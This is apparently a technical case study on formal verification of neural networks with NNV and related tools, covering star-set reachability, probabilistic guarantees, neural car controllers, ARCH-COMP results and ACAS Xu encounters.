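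In the paper's example, a 4 × 4 image has three pixels that belong to a digit 1 and 13 that belong to the background. An attack darkens two pixels, and the network then labels two background pixels as part of a 7. The robustness value is 14/16, or 87.5%, and the sensitivity is 2/2 = 1. The IoU is 11/13 for the background, 1 for the digit 1 and 0 for the nonexistent 7, so the average is 0.615.

The robustness value can be misleadingly high when most of an image is background. If the digit 1 in this example disappeared completely, the value would still be 13/16, or 81%. The robust IoU is much more sensitive to such errors, although one or two stray pixels with a new label can also reduce it sharply.

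Pal and colleagues applied these measures to three networks that segment MNIST digits, darkening between one and five pixels by one grey level in each of 100 images. On average, more than 783.8 of the 784 pixels stayed robust, and the robust IoU stayed above 0.97. The attack was very mild, so these high values are unsurprising.

### Relaxed reachability

Most of the time in the VGG19 analysis went into ReLU and max-pooling layers, where NNV solves linear programs. Relaxed reachability, which Tran and colleagues introduced for segmentation, solves them for only some of the neurons and uses bounds that take less computation for the rest. The user sets the balance with a relaxation factor. According to VeriVITAL's *reachOptions Reference*, a factor of 0 means full linear programming and a factor of 1 means none.

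The faster bounds are the same range estimates, which ignore the inequalities that connect the predicate variables. Suppose a neuron computes max(0, a) for an input a between −1 and 1, and β represents its output. The triangle relaxation requires β ≥ 0, β ≥ a and β ≤ (a + 1)/2. If a neuron in the next layer receives β − a, linear programming gives an input range of 0 to 1, so the neuron is stable. The separate ranges, −1 to 1 for a and 0 to 1 for β, give only −1 to 2, so NNV treats the neuron as unstable and adds an unnecessary triangle relaxation.

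NNV can select which neurons to solve linear programs for based on the width of their estimated ranges or the area of their triangles. Tumlin and colleagues compared the range-based version, at 50% relaxation, with full approximate analysis. They used the 40 ACAS Xu instances from their comparison with exact analysis and 50 instances from the RL benchmark.

| Benchmark | Relaxation | Proved | Violated | Unknown | Mean time |
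|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming intruder | None | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0.69 s |
| Oncoming intruder | 50% | 1 | 2 | 17 | 0.30 s |
| Slower intruder | None | 9 | 3 | 8 | 0.90 s |
| Slower intruder | 50% | 1 | 2 | 17 | 0.30 s |
| RL | None | 32 | 14 | 4 | 0.14 s |
| RL | 50% | 32 | 14 | 4 | 0.08 s |

On ACAS Xu, relaxation cut the time by more than half but lost 17 of the 19 proofs, while on RL it lost none. A user therefore can't tell from the relaxation factor alone how much precision a network will lose. These networks are also small enough that full approximate analysis takes less than a second, so there is little reason to relax it.

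Relaxation is more useful for images, which require far more linear programs, but memory remains a problem. VeriVITAL reports that both NNV's star methods and α,β-CROWN ran out of memory on large segmentation networks. NNV now offers weaker, sampling-based guarantees for these networks.

### NNV3 and MathWorks' verifier

Tumlin and colleagues also compared NNV3 with MathWorks' AI Verification Library on image classifiers. One test used MNIST-ResNet-8, a small residual network, in which some layers' inputs are added to later outputs. The library used DeepPoly's method, and NNV3 used relaxed reachability with a factor of 50%, choosing neurons by area.

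Both programs proved all 25 test images at each of four perturbation sizes, so they differed only in speed.

| Largest change per pixel | MathWorks | NNV3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 10.3 s | 6.1 s |
| 2/255 | 10.3 s | 8.8 s |
| 4/255 | 10.3 s | 13.9 s |
| 8/255 | 10.4 s | 34.9 s |

NNV3 was faster for the two smaller changes and more than three times slower for the largest. The star method's running time still depends on the size of the input set, while DeepPoly's method takes about the same time regardless. The leading programs in VNN-COMP also rely on bounds that take little computation, which they compute on graphics cards.

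OVAL21, a set of image-classifier problems from VNN-COMP, was much harder. Tumlin and colleagues used 30 instances, with a 15-minute limit for each. For these, MathWorks' library used interval bounds, and NNV3 used approximate stars without relaxation.

| Program | Proved | Violated | Unknown | Timed out | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathWorks | 0 | 9 | 21 | 0 | 0.28 s |
| NNV3 | 0 | 10 | 14 | 6 | 33.47 s |

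Neither program proved any of the instances. NNV3 found ten violations, one more than the other program, but it left 20 of the 30 instances unsettled and took over 100 times as long on average. Its violations may not be evidence for star sets. According to VeriVITAL's *Verification Methods*, in VNN-COMP NNV tries random inputs first and computes a reachable set only if none of them violates the property.

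## Graphs, video, altered weights and probabilistic guarantees

An ImageStar differs from an ordinary star set only in that its centre and basis vectors have the shape of images. In NNV3, Tumlin and colleagues turned this idea into a general template. If T is any space of numerical arrays with a fixed shape, a star set over T is

{ c + α₁v₁ + … + α_m v_m : Cα ≤ d },

where c and v₁, …, v_m are arrays in T. Affine layers remain exact whatever the shape of the arrays, so to support a new kind of data, a developer mainly has to program how each type of layer acts on arrays of that shape.

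| Set | Shape of the arrays | What a basis array represents |
|---|---|---|
| Star | List of numbers | One way the inputs can vary |
| ImageStar | Height × width × channels | A pattern of change in an image |
| VolumeStar | Height × width × channels × frames | A pattern of change across a video or 3D scan |
| GraphStar | Nodes × features and edges × features | A change in the data attached to a graph |
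| ModelStar | Output of the altered layer | The effect of changing one or more weights |

### Video and power grids

Some video classifiers use three-dimensional convolutions, which slide a filter through time as well as across the picture. Tumlin and colleagues tested VolumeStars on a classifier for four-frame videos of handwritten digits. NNV3 verified seven of ten videos whether every pixel in every frame could change by up to one, two or three grey levels. It returned "unknown" for the other three and took about 36 seconds per video. Ten videos are too few to estimate a success rate, since seven successes are compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Longer videos need more basis arrays and more memory.

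A graph neural network processes data attached to the nodes and edges of a graph. In a power grid, the nodes are buses, the junctions where lines meet, and the edges are the lines. The network predicts the voltage at each bus from the power entering or leaving it, and some versions also use the electrical properties of the lines. Engineers use such networks as fast substitutes for numerical solvers. Each layer applies an affine operation that combines a node's values with those of its neighbours, and then applies a ReLU. NNV3 propagates GraphStars exactly through the affine operation and uses the triangle relaxation for the ReLU.

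The safety property requires every predicted voltage to stay within 5% of its nominal value. Tumlin and colleagues checked it for three network designs on a standard 24-bus grid, with only ten sets of grid data per design. Verifying larger grids is feasible because, in a three-layer network, a bus's predicted voltage depends only on buses within three lines of it. VeriVITAL's *Graph Neural Network Reachability* reports that on a 118-bus grid this neighbourhood usually contains 15 to 35 buses. Analysing only the neighbourhood reduces the number of ReLUs by a factor of three to eight and keeps verification under 90 seconds for input changes of up to 0.01.

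These proofs concern the network's predictions, so they do not show that the actual voltages are safe if the network is inaccurate. They also may not cover cases where a feature varies independently at each bus. VeriVITAL describes a set with one basis array per feature, covering all the buses. If the software follows this description, a single predicate variable raises or lowers that feature at every bus together. Independent variation would require a separate basis array for each bus and feature.

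### Altered weights

Computers often store a network's weights at reduced precision, and faulty or analogue hardware can change them further. The ModelStar method checks whether the network's answer stays the same under such changes. Suppose a layer's weight matrix has rows (2, 1) and (3, 5), its constant vector is zero and its input is (1, 2). The output is (4, 13). If the weight 5 can change by α, the output becomes (4, 13 + 2α), and the possible outputs form a star with centre (4, 13) and basis vector (0, 2).

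In general, let the matrix M_j record which weights the variable α_j changes, and by how much. The altered layer then computes

(W + α₁M₁ + … + α_m M_m)x + b = (Wx + b) + α₁M₁x + … + α_m M_m x,

so the basis vectors are M₁x, …, M_m x. This is exact for a single input x. If the input can vary too, perhaps because an earlier layer also has altered weights, products of variables appear. For example, (1 + α)(2 + β) contains the term αβ, which a linear star set cannot represent. NNV3 replaces these products with new predicate variables that cover their possible values, which adds error.

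*ModelStar* (Zubair, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of basis vectors needed to represent changes to a layer's weights. In a fully connected layer, each weight affects only one neuron, so all the weights leading into a neuron can share one basis vector without loss of precision. A layer with 65,536 weights and 256 neurons needs only 256 basis vectors. In a convolutional layer, each weight affects many output pixels, and merging the vectors loses the connection between those pixels. Zubair and colleagues tested the method on a digit classifier with 20 images. In the first two convolutional layers, where they did not merge, they could verify every image with changes of up to 0.5% and 0.2% of the weight range, respectively. In the next three layers, where they merged, the limit was between about 0.03% and 0.05%.

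Tumlin and colleagues compared ModelStar with an earlier method, Certificated-Robust, on another digit classifier. They let every weight in the fourth layer vary by up to 0.2% of the range between the layer's smallest and largest weights. ModelStar verified 69 of 100 images and Certificated-Robust verified 13. Zubair and colleagues found a similar gap for changes of 0.03% in the first layer, where ModelStar verified 189 of 200 images and Certificated-Robust verified 52. They used their own implementation of Certificated-Robust because the original code was unavailable. It was faster than ModelStar on the later layers.

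A change of 0.2% is about the largest rounding error in 8-bit storage, according to VeriVITAL's *Weight Perturbation Verification (ModelStar)*. But this test altered only one layer, while 8-bit storage rounds the weights in every layer. When the rounded weights are known, running the network with them is enough to check a single image. ModelStar is more useful when nobody knows the exact changes in advance, as with analogue hardware.

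### Fairness on census data

To verify fairness, NNV3 uses ordinary star sets with a basis vector for each personal characteristic that can vary. Tumlin and colleagues tested two small classifiers on the Adult Census dataset. Counterfactual fairness requires that the classification stay the same when only a sensitive attribute changes. NNV3 certified this for 89% of the people tested with one network and 87% with the other. Individual fairness also allows small changes to the other characteristics. When these could vary by up to 0.10, the certified share fell to 22% and 27%.

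If a sensitive attribute has only two possible values, running the network twice is enough to test counterfactual fairness, so set-based analysis is more useful for testing individual fairness. Neither test detects indirect discrimination through a characteristic that stays fixed, such as occupation.

NNV3 cannot yet analyse attention layers, which most language models use. Tumlin and colleagues describe all these experiments as feasibility demonstrations. The laboratory is developing n2v, a Python version of the tool.

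### Conformal verification

A segmentation network for street scenes can have about 2.5 million outputs. For networks this large, NNV3 offers a method based on random samples, which Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues introduced in *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks*. It uses conformal inference, a statistical technique that turns a sample of errors into a bound on future errors. It works as follows:

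1. NNV draws random inputs from the input set, using a specified distribution such as the uniform one, and runs the network on them.
2. It trains a surrogate, either a linear model or a small ReLU network, to imitate the large network on these inputs. It then computes the surrogate's reachable set with star sets.
3. It draws a fresh sample from the same distribution, called the calibration set, and gives each input a score, R = max_k |e_k|/τ_k. Here e_k is the surrogate's error in output k, measured from the average error in training, and τ_k is the largest such deviation in training.
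4. It sorts the calibration scores and selects one near the top, R*.
5. It adds a box to the surrogate's reachable set, which allows each output k to deviate by up to τ_k R* from the average error.

Suppose a network has one output, the surrogate's set runs from 0 to 2, and the average error is 0. If τR* = 0.1, the inflated set runs from −0.1 to 2.1. A poor surrogate makes the set larger and less useful, but the guarantee still holds.

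Taking the maximum over all outputs gives one score per input, so the bound covers every output at once. With separate bounds for millions of outputs, the small chances of failure could add up and make the overall guarantee meaningless.

The inflated set is an ordinary star set, and NNV checks it against the unsafe set in the usual way. But it may leave out some outputs that the network can produce, so it is not an over-approximation. The guarantee is that, with at least 99.9% confidence over the choice of calibration set, a new random input has at least a 99.9% chance (the coverage) of producing an output inside the inflated set. The confidence allows for an unlucky calibration set that makes the surrogate look more accurate than it is.

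Tumlin and colleagues used these levels to check TinyYOLO, an object detector. They selected three of the benchmark's 72 properties at random, and NNV3 verified each in 111 to 132 seconds. Three properties are too few to show how often the method succeeds. NNV's default settings are weaker, at 99% coverage and 99% confidence, according to VeriVITAL's *Conformal Prediction Setup*.

### Why 9,230 samples are enough

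Each TinyYOLO property required 9,230 calibration inputs. To see where this number comes from, let t be the score that a random input exceeds with probability 0.001. The inflated set has less than 99.9% coverage only if R* is below t. If R* is the second-largest score, this means that at most one calibration score exceeds t. The probability that none or exactly one of m scores does so is

0.999^m + m × 0.001 × 0.999^(m−1).

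For m = 9,230, the two terms are about 0.0000976 and 0.0009018, which add up to 0.0009994, just under the permitted 0.001. For m = 9,229, the total is 0.0010003, so 9,230 is the smallest m that works. This strongly suggests that NNV3 uses the second-largest score.

*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) used the second-largest of 8,000 scores and reported 99.9% coverage with 99.7% confidence, which matches the formula. Other ranks can be chosen. Using the largest score would require only 6,905 samples, but a single unusual error would then determine the size of the set. In an example with 200,000 samples, Hashemi and colleagues used the third-largest score.

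Their original surrogate was a small ReLU network, and computing its reachable set took too much time or memory when many pixels could vary. In the 2025 follow-up, Hashemi and colleagues replaced it with a "clipping block", which runs the original network, compresses the output to fewer dimensions, and moves it to the nearest point in the convex hull of the training outputs (the smallest convex set that contains them). The hull is then the surrogate's reachable set, so no star has to pass through a network. The method took an average of 18 minutes per image for a network with 8.3 million outputs.

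### What coverage leaves open

A conformal "safe" result does not prove that every input is safe. Up to one input in a thousand may produce an output outside the set, and an adversary can choose such an input. The guarantee also depends on the sampling distribution. Uniform sampling mostly produces images with random noise, so the result is much better evidence about random disturbances than about attacks. A classifier that tolerates random noise may still fail on a carefully designed change.

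For one property chosen in advance, plain testing can give the same guarantee without a surrogate or reachable set. If 6,905 random inputs all satisfy the property, then with 99.9% confidence at least 99.9% of inputs do. But with a conformal set, NNV can check many properties, including the label of every pixel, without drawing a new sample for each. A different input image still needs a new calibration set.

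Randomised smoothing, another statistical method, classifies many copies of an image with random noise added and uses the most common answer. Its guarantee covers every image within a certain distance, including ones an adversary picks, but applies to this noise-averaged classifier instead of the original network. On a street-scene network, Hashemi and colleagues' conformal method left less than 0.08% of pixels uncertified, while two smoothing methods left between 5% and 39%. The guarantees differ, so these figures don't show that conformal verification is better overall.

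### StarV and the probability of violation

StarV is a Python tool from Hoang-Dung Tran's group at the University of Florida. It includes a version of ImageStars that saves memory by storing only nonzero entries. In *StarV*, Tran, Choi and colleagues used it to verify VGG16 on an image in which 3,000 pixels could change, while NNV ran out of memory at 200. Each pixel could change by only a thousandth of a grey level, so the result again shows more about the tool's capacity than about the network's robustness.

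StarV can also compute the probability of a violation. It uses a ProbStar, a star set whose predicate variables follow a truncated Gaussian distribution (a bell curve cut off at fixed limits). StarV uses exact analysis to find every counterexample, as in the ACAS Xu case, then computes the probability of each violating region and adds the results.

The small network in that case had counterexamples covering about 14% of its input square. If every input were equally likely, the probability of violation would also be about 14%. The probability would be lower under a Gaussian centred on the square, because the counterexamples lie away from the centre.

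Tran and colleagues applied this method to 90 queries about unsafe ACAS Xu networks, which took about 24 hours on 16 cores. On one network, the violation probability for the oncoming-intruder property was 0.986574. StarV assigned exactly the same probability to the whole input region, so the network violated the property everywhere in that region. For property 2 on another network, the violation probability was only about nine in a million. An ordinary verifier reports both networks as "violated", without showing how much these probabilities differ.

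However, some of the published probabilities are inconsistent. For the property 2 example, ten million random samples produced four violations, a probability of 0.4 in a million. The exact analysis predicts about 90 violations, and chance can't plausibly explain the difference. StarV also has a faster mode that discards unlikely stars and returns lower and upper bounds. For the oncoming-intruder example, its upper bound was 0.985307, below the supposedly exact value. Numerical errors in computing Gaussian probabilities might explain both problems, but Tran and colleagues do not discuss them. The very small probabilities therefore need independent checks.

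The faster mode can also be too imprecise to be useful. For property 2, it cut the time from 1,287 to 228 seconds but could only place the probability between about 0.0004% and 5.4%.

### Proof, coverage and probability

| Method | What a result establishes | Assumed input distribution | Can an unsafe input remain after a favourable result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact or approximate stars | No input in the set violates the property | None | No |
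| Conformal verification | With a stated confidence, at least a stated share of random inputs are safe | The one used for sampling | Yes |
| ProbStar, exact | The probability that a random input is unsafe | Truncated Gaussian | Yes, unless the probability is zero |

Of these guarantees, only a proof holds against an adversary who can choose any input in the set. For sensor noise or other random disturbances, coverage or a violation probability may be more informative than "violated" alone, if the assumed distribution resembles the real one. Conformal verification also works on networks too large for exact analysis, while an exact ProbStar calculation has to explore the same paths as an exact proof. VNN-COMP has to decide how to score probabilistic answers alongside proofs, which is a question for the case on the competition.

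## Cars with neural controllers

A network that drives a car runs many times a second, and each output changes its next input. *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control* (Tran, Cai and colleagues, 2019) extended NNV's star-set analysis to this closed loop and tested it on an emergency brake. The cruise-control problem described in the introduction appeared in the 2020 paper on NNV.

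### One control period

The method is exact when the plant is linear and moves in discrete steps,

x_{k+1} = A x_k + B u_k,

where x_k is the plant's state and u_k the command from the controller, a ReLU network. The network receives the sensor readings y_k = C x_k. NNV starts each control period with a star ⟨c, V, P⟩ that contains the possible states, and then takes four steps:

1. It computes the star of sensor readings, ⟨Cc, CV, P⟩.
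2. It passes this star through the network with exact analysis. The result is a union of control stars ⟨c̃ⱼ, Ṽⱼ, Pⱼ⟩. Each predicate Pⱼ contains P and the inequalities from the splits, so it selects the states that lead to those commands.
3. It computes the plant's next states for each control star, ⟨Ac + Bc̃ⱼ, AV + BṼⱼ, Pⱼ⟩.
4. It checks the new stars against the unsafe set and uses them as the starting states for the next period.

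NNV can add the matrices AV and BṼⱼ in step 3 because both multiply the same predicate variables. These shared variables capture how the controller's command depends on the state. HyLAA's analysis of wind and sensor noise had to use new variables for each input, since any gust can occur in any state.

Losing this dependency can make the analysis too imprecise to be useful. Suppose that x′ = x + u, the controller computes u = −0.5x, and x starts between −1 and 1. With a shared variable, x = α and u = −0.5α, so x′ = 0.5α, which lies between −0.5 and 0.5. If the program stores only the range of u, from −0.5 to 0.5, it must include the case where x = 1 and u = 0.5, although the controller never outputs 0.5 when x = 1. The computed range of x′ is then −1.5 to 1.5.

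| Steps | Shared variable kept | Shared variable lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.5 | ±1.5 |
| 2 | ±0.25 | ±2.25 |
| 10 | ±0.001 | ±57.7 |

The controller brings the state steadily towards zero, but the second calculation can't even rule out that the state grows without limit.

### One box per step

Exact analysis may split the set of states in every control period, so the number of stars can grow quickly. NNV therefore has a faster option that uses linear programs at the end of each period to find the smallest box around all the stars, then starts the next period from that box.

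Within each period, the state and the command still share variables, but the box discards the relationships between the state variables, such as a tendency for faster cars to be closer to an obstacle. How much this matters depends on the plant. In the oscillator from the case on linear systems, the states rotate around the origin. A square that turns by 45 degrees needs a box √2 times as wide, so drawing a new box after every eighth of a turn makes the set 16 times too wide after one full turn.

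The box also loses the link to the starting states. Exact analysis keeps the original predicate variables throughout, so NNV can construct the complete set of starting states that lead to a violation. With boxes, NNV has to search for counterexamples by simulation.

### An emergency brake

Tran and colleagues trained a braking controller in CARLA, a driving simulator, for a car approaching a stationary vehicle. The network takes the distance d to the vehicle and the car's speed v, and outputs a braking force between 0 and 1. It has hidden layers of 50 and 30 ReLU neurons. They trained it with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network by trial and error to earn a higher reward. The reward penalised collisions and stopping too far from the vehicle. Each training run started with the car about 100 metres from the vehicle and travelling at between 90 and 100 kilometres per hour.

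For verification, they replaced the simulator with a simple linear model that has a time step of 1/15 second:

d_{k+1} = d_k − v_k/15, v_{k+1} = v_k + u_k/15.

Here u is the car's acceleration, but the controller outputs a braking force. A second network with 80 neurons converts this force and the current speed into an acceleration. The dependency is especially important here because the speed reaches the second network both directly and through the first network's output. A method that loses this dependency has to consider braking forces that the controller never applies at the current speed.

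The experiment started with distances of 97 to 97.5 metres and speeds of 25.2 to 25.5 metres per second. After only two steps, the bounds from NNV's older polytope method and an interval method were too loose to be useful. The star method with boxes stayed very close to the exact bounds for all 50 steps and took much less time than exact analysis.

| Time steps | Exact stars | Stars with one box per step |
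|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 s | 21 s |
| 20 | 163 s | 43 s |
| 30 | 400 s | 64 s |
| 50 | 831 s | 104 s |

The car counts as safe while the time until a collision, if it keeps its current acceleration, is longer than the time it needs to stop with full braking. In this model, stopping from speed v takes about v/12.5 seconds. At constant speed, the condition means that the distance must exceed v²/12.5, twice the distance that full braking needs.

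NNV proved this condition for 60 steps, or four seconds. In a simulated run from a similar start, the car took 8.5 seconds to stop, 1.88 metres from the obstacle. The proof shows that full braking could still prevent a collision at any step in the first four seconds, but not that the network itself will stop the car in time. It also leaves out the last few metres, where the margin is smallest.

Tran and colleagues also searched for the highest safe starting speed at each distance by raising the upper limit on the speed until NNV could no longer prove safety. The last column below gives the highest speed from which full braking would stop the car in time, calculated from the near end of each distance range with their stopping-distance formula, v²/25.

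| Starting distance | Highest speed proved safe | Limit for full braking |
|---|---|---|
| 10–20 m | 4 m/s | 16 m/s |
| 30–40 m | 8 m/s | 27 m/s |
| 50–60 m | 15 m/s | 35 m/s |
| 70–80 m | 21 m/s | 42 m/s |
| 90–100 m | 26 m/s | 47 m/s |

They described the result as all the safe starting conditions, but the analysis is approximate, so the true limits could be higher. The training may also explain part of the gap. Every training run began far from the obstacle, so the network probably had little practice at short distances except at low speed, near the end of a stop.

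These results are for the linear model, which matched CARLA well in test runs. However, full braking in the model decelerates the car at 12.5 metres per second squared, more than most road cars can manage.

### Cruise control

The 2020 study asked whether a following car keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the lead car brakes hard. The controller has five layers of 20 ReLU neurons. Each car's position x, speed v and acceleration γ obey

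ẋ = v, v̇ = γ, γ̇ = −2γ + 2a − μv²,

where a is the commanded acceleration. The actual acceleration takes about half a second to approach the command. The last term represents friction, with μ = 0.0001. The lead car's command is a = −5, and the network sets the following car's command.

Tran and colleagues analysed a linear version of the plant, obtained by setting μ to 0 and using steps of 0.1 seconds, and a nonlinear version that keeps the friction term. For each of six ranges of the lead car's initial speed, they used approximate analysis and, where a proof failed, ran 1,000 random simulations.

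| Lead car's initial speed | Linear plant | Time | Nonlinear plant | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29–30 m/s | Safe | 9.6 s | Violated | 347 s |
| 28–29 m/s | Safe | 9.5 s | Violated | 278 s |
| 27–28 m/s | Safe | 9.8 s | Violated | 290 s |
| 26–27 m/s | Violated | 17.8 s | Violated | 316 s |
| 25–26 m/s | Violated | 19.2 s | Violated | 306 s |
| 24–25 m/s | Violated | 18.1 s | Violated | 372 s |

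The linear results make physical sense, since a slower lead car leaves less room. The nonlinear results surprised Tran and colleagues, who suggested that the controller performed worse because it was trained with the linear model. They warned that controllers trained in simulation may fail on real systems for the same reason.

The warning is reasonable, but friction alone is a doubtful explanation here. At 30 metres per second, friction changes a car's acceleration by only about 0.045 metres per second squared, which moves the car by less than 0.6 metres over five seconds. Friction on the lead car reduces the gap, while friction on the following car increases it. Such a small effect could change the verdict only if the linear system was barely safe or the network was very sensitive to small changes. Some other difference between the two analyses may have contributed.

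### What a nonlinear plant changes

Superposition does not hold for a nonlinear plant, so NNV uses CORA, a MATLAB toolbox from the Technical University of Munich, to compute the plant's reachable states. CORA divides each control period into shorter steps. For each step, it replaces the plant's differential equation with a linear approximation and enlarges the result enough to cover the approximation error. NNV then passes the set of states at the end of the period to the network as a star.

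This has one advantage over the linear method. CORA's sets cover every moment between control steps, while the linear method, like HyLAA, checks only the steps themselves. However, the analysis loses precision in three ways:

- CORA uses zonotopes, which can't store the inequalities that NNV added when it split the set at a ReLU.
- CORA receives the states and the commands as two separate sets and allows any state to occur with any command. This is the error that widened the range in the example above.
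- The linear approximation adds an error of its own, which grows roughly with the square of the set's width.

For example, suppose x lies between −1 and 1 and a later calculation uses x² + x. The exact range is −0.25 to 2. The best linear approximation to x² at x = 0 is zero, so a program that uses it must replace x² with a new variable e between 0 and 1. The sum x + e then ranges from −1 to 2, because the program no longer keeps track of how e depends on x.

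Splitting the set helps. If the program approximates x² at −0.5 for negative x and at 0.5 for positive x, it gets the exact range in this example. But halving the range of every variable in a four-variable plant produces 16 pieces, each of which needs its own analysis.

Two other representations avoid much of this loss by storing the polynomial itself. A Taylor model is a polynomial in the starting values plus a small interval that covers the remaining error. A polynomial zonotope is like a zonotope but also allows products and powers of the weights, such as α², so it can represent curved sets. Both can store x² + x as α² + α and preserve the connection between the two terms. Both must still approximate functions that are not polynomials, and a program must limit the number of terms as the analysis continues.

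### ARCH-COMP

ARCH-COMP is a yearly competition for programs that verify continuous and hybrid systems. Its category for neural controllers began in 2019, when NNV, Sherlock and Verisig attempted five problems, according to the *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report* (2019). Vanderbilt researchers help run the category, and NNV took part from 2019 to 2025. The organisers call the competition friendly and do not rank the programs.

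Early running times are hard to compare because each team still used its own computers in 2021 (Johnson, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2021, *ARCH-COMP21 Category Report*). The teams began using shared hardware in 2023, when CORA, JuliaReach and NNV attempted ten problems (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2023, *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report*).

The 2024 competition had 12 problems and two new programs, CROWN-Reach and GoTube. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024) describes GoTube as a statistical method whose bounds hold at a confidence level the user chooses. It also reports that NNV had become up to ten times faster on two controllers for TORA, in which a rotating weight has to stabilise a cart attached to a spring.

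The table shows results from *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025). It leaves out VerticalCAS, an aircraft problem that the next case covers, and a spacecraft-docking problem that no program settled. Times are in seconds, "V" means the program proved a violation, and a dash means it reported no result.

| Problem | NNV | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
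| Cruise control | 26.8 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| TORA, ReLU controller | 25.0 | 9.7 | 2.8 | 232 |
| TORA, tanh controller | 63.5 | 3.2 | 7.5 | 0.4 |
| TORA, sigmoid controller | 118 | 6.0 | 5.3 | 0.5 |
| Single pendulum | 99.5 | 3.8 | 0.6 | 11.1 |
| Airplane | V, 36.0 | V, 2.7 | V, 5.6 | V, 4.7 |
| Robot navigation, robust controller | 405 | 2.0 | 20.9 | 5.2 |
| Robot navigation, standard controller | Unknown | 423 | 129 | Unknown |
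| Unicycle | Unknown | 8.1 | 10.1 | 16.3 |
| Double pendulum, first controller | Unknown | Unknown | 66.7 | 2,399 |
| Double pendulum, second controller | Unknown | V, 5.2 | V, 1.2 | V, 0.8 |
| Attitude control | Unknown | 3.4 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| Quadrotor | Unknown | 30.4 | 3,485 | Unknown |
| Cart and pole | Unknown | 241 (smaller starting set) | Unknown | – |

NNV settled seven of these 14 instances, JuliaReach 11, and CORA and CROWN-Reach 13 each, although CORA settled the cart and pole only for a smaller starting set. NNV was also the slowest program on six of the seven instances it settled. CORA, which is also written in MATLAB and ran on the same machine, was about nine times faster than NNV on cruise control and about 200 times faster on the robust navigation controller, so the programming language can't explain NNV's slowness.

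The cruise-control result does not contradict the 2020 study, which tested a different scenario. Both use the same plant and controller size, but here the lead car starts faster and farther away than in the 2020 study, and brakes at 2 metres per second squared instead of 5.

### Why the other programs do better

CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for both the network and the plant. Its method for neural controllers comes partly from a 2023 paper that Bak co-wrote. CROWN-Reach uses Taylor models for the plant and bounds the network's outputs with linear functions of its inputs. It substitutes the Taylor models into those functions, so the computed command still depends on the state. JuliaReach also uses Taylor models for the plant but analyses the network with zonotopes.

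NNV needed to divide the starting states into more regions than JuliaReach did, which supports the idea that NNV loses precision in the plant. For the single pendulum, whose equation contains the sine of the angle, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report that NNV used 1,400 regions and JuliaReach used 12. For TORA, NNV used 768 regions with the tanh controller and 384 with the sigmoid controller, while JuliaReach did not need to divide the starting states for either.

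TORA's ReLU controller gave the opposite result. NNV verified it in 25 seconds, while JuliaReach had to divide the starting states into 240 boxes and took 232 seconds. Star sets handle ReLU networks best, and the plant is almost linear, with 0.1 times the sine of an angle as its only nonlinear term. The comparison suggests that star sets still work well for the controller and that the main difficulty is combining them with a nonlinear plant.

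No method was best on every problem. CORA verified the 12-variable quadrotor in half a minute, while CROWN-Reach divided the starting states into 1,024 boxes and took almost an hour. On the first double-pendulum controller, CORA returned "unknown", but both programs that use Taylor models succeeded after dividing the starting states.

A fifth program, immrax, took only 0.07 seconds on cruise control, but it solved a different problem. In the other programs, the network updates its command at fixed intervals and holds it constant in between, while in immrax the command changes continuously. A proof for one version doesn't carry over to the other. For example, the single pendulum is safe when the controller acts every 0.05 seconds, but immrax found a violation under continuous control.

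### Controllers that are easier to verify

The navigation problem compares two ways of training a controller. A robot has to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal within six seconds, and the two networks are the same size. The standard network was trained on individual states, and the robust one on whole sets of states, which taught it to behave similarly in similar situations. CORA took 423 seconds to verify the standard controller and two seconds to verify the robust one. NNV and JuliaReach could verify only the robust one. On this problem, the change in training affected CORA's running time more than most differences between programs did, though a single pair of networks is limited evidence.

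Frequent control steps make verification harder, even for small networks. The cart-and-pole controller acts every 0.02 seconds, and the problem lasts ten seconds, so the analysis must pass through the network 500 times. Cruise control needs only 50 passes. CORA succeeded after shrinking the starting range of each of the four variables to 40% of its original width, which leaves less than 3% of the starting set. None of the controllers in the competition has more than about a thousand neurons.

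The 2026 competition reused the 12 problems with CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. NNV did not take part, although the first three authors listed on *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) are Vanderbilt researchers. The report does not explain NNV's absence. The verdicts of the four remaining programs hardly changed, and the largest improvement was in JuliaReach's speed. Its time for TORA's ReLU controller fell from 232 to 66 seconds, still longer than NNV's 25 seconds the year before.

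## Collision avoidance over a whole encounter

The oncoming-intruder and slower-intruder properties of the ACAS Xu networks each concern a single advisory. The system issues a new advisory every second, so a one-minute encounter involves about 60, and a later advisory can reverse a good one.

Each advisory also depends on the earlier ones. Each turn changes the distance and angles that the next network receives, and the previous advisory helps determine which network is used. If both aircraft stay at the same altitude, the system switches between five of its 45 networks. If one is climbing or descending, the time until they lose vertical separation falls every second, so the system also uses the other networks.

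To verify a whole encounter, a program has to prove that the aircraft never have a near mid-air collision, in which they are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically.

### Ten encounters analysed forwards

In *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties* (2021), Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues designed ten encounters that put two aircraft on a collision course at the same altitude. One aircraft, the intruder, flies straight. The other, the ownship, carries the system and receives an advisory every two seconds. In nine of the encounters both aircraft fly in roughly the same direction, because US rules assign different altitudes to eastbound and westbound traffic.

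The analysis moves sets of states forward in time, as in the car studies, but one set of positions can lead to several advisories. NNV therefore records which set produced each advisory. Otherwise it would have to combine every advisory with every set. In an example with two possible advisories per set, combining them all would produce 781,250 sets by the tenth step instead of 512.

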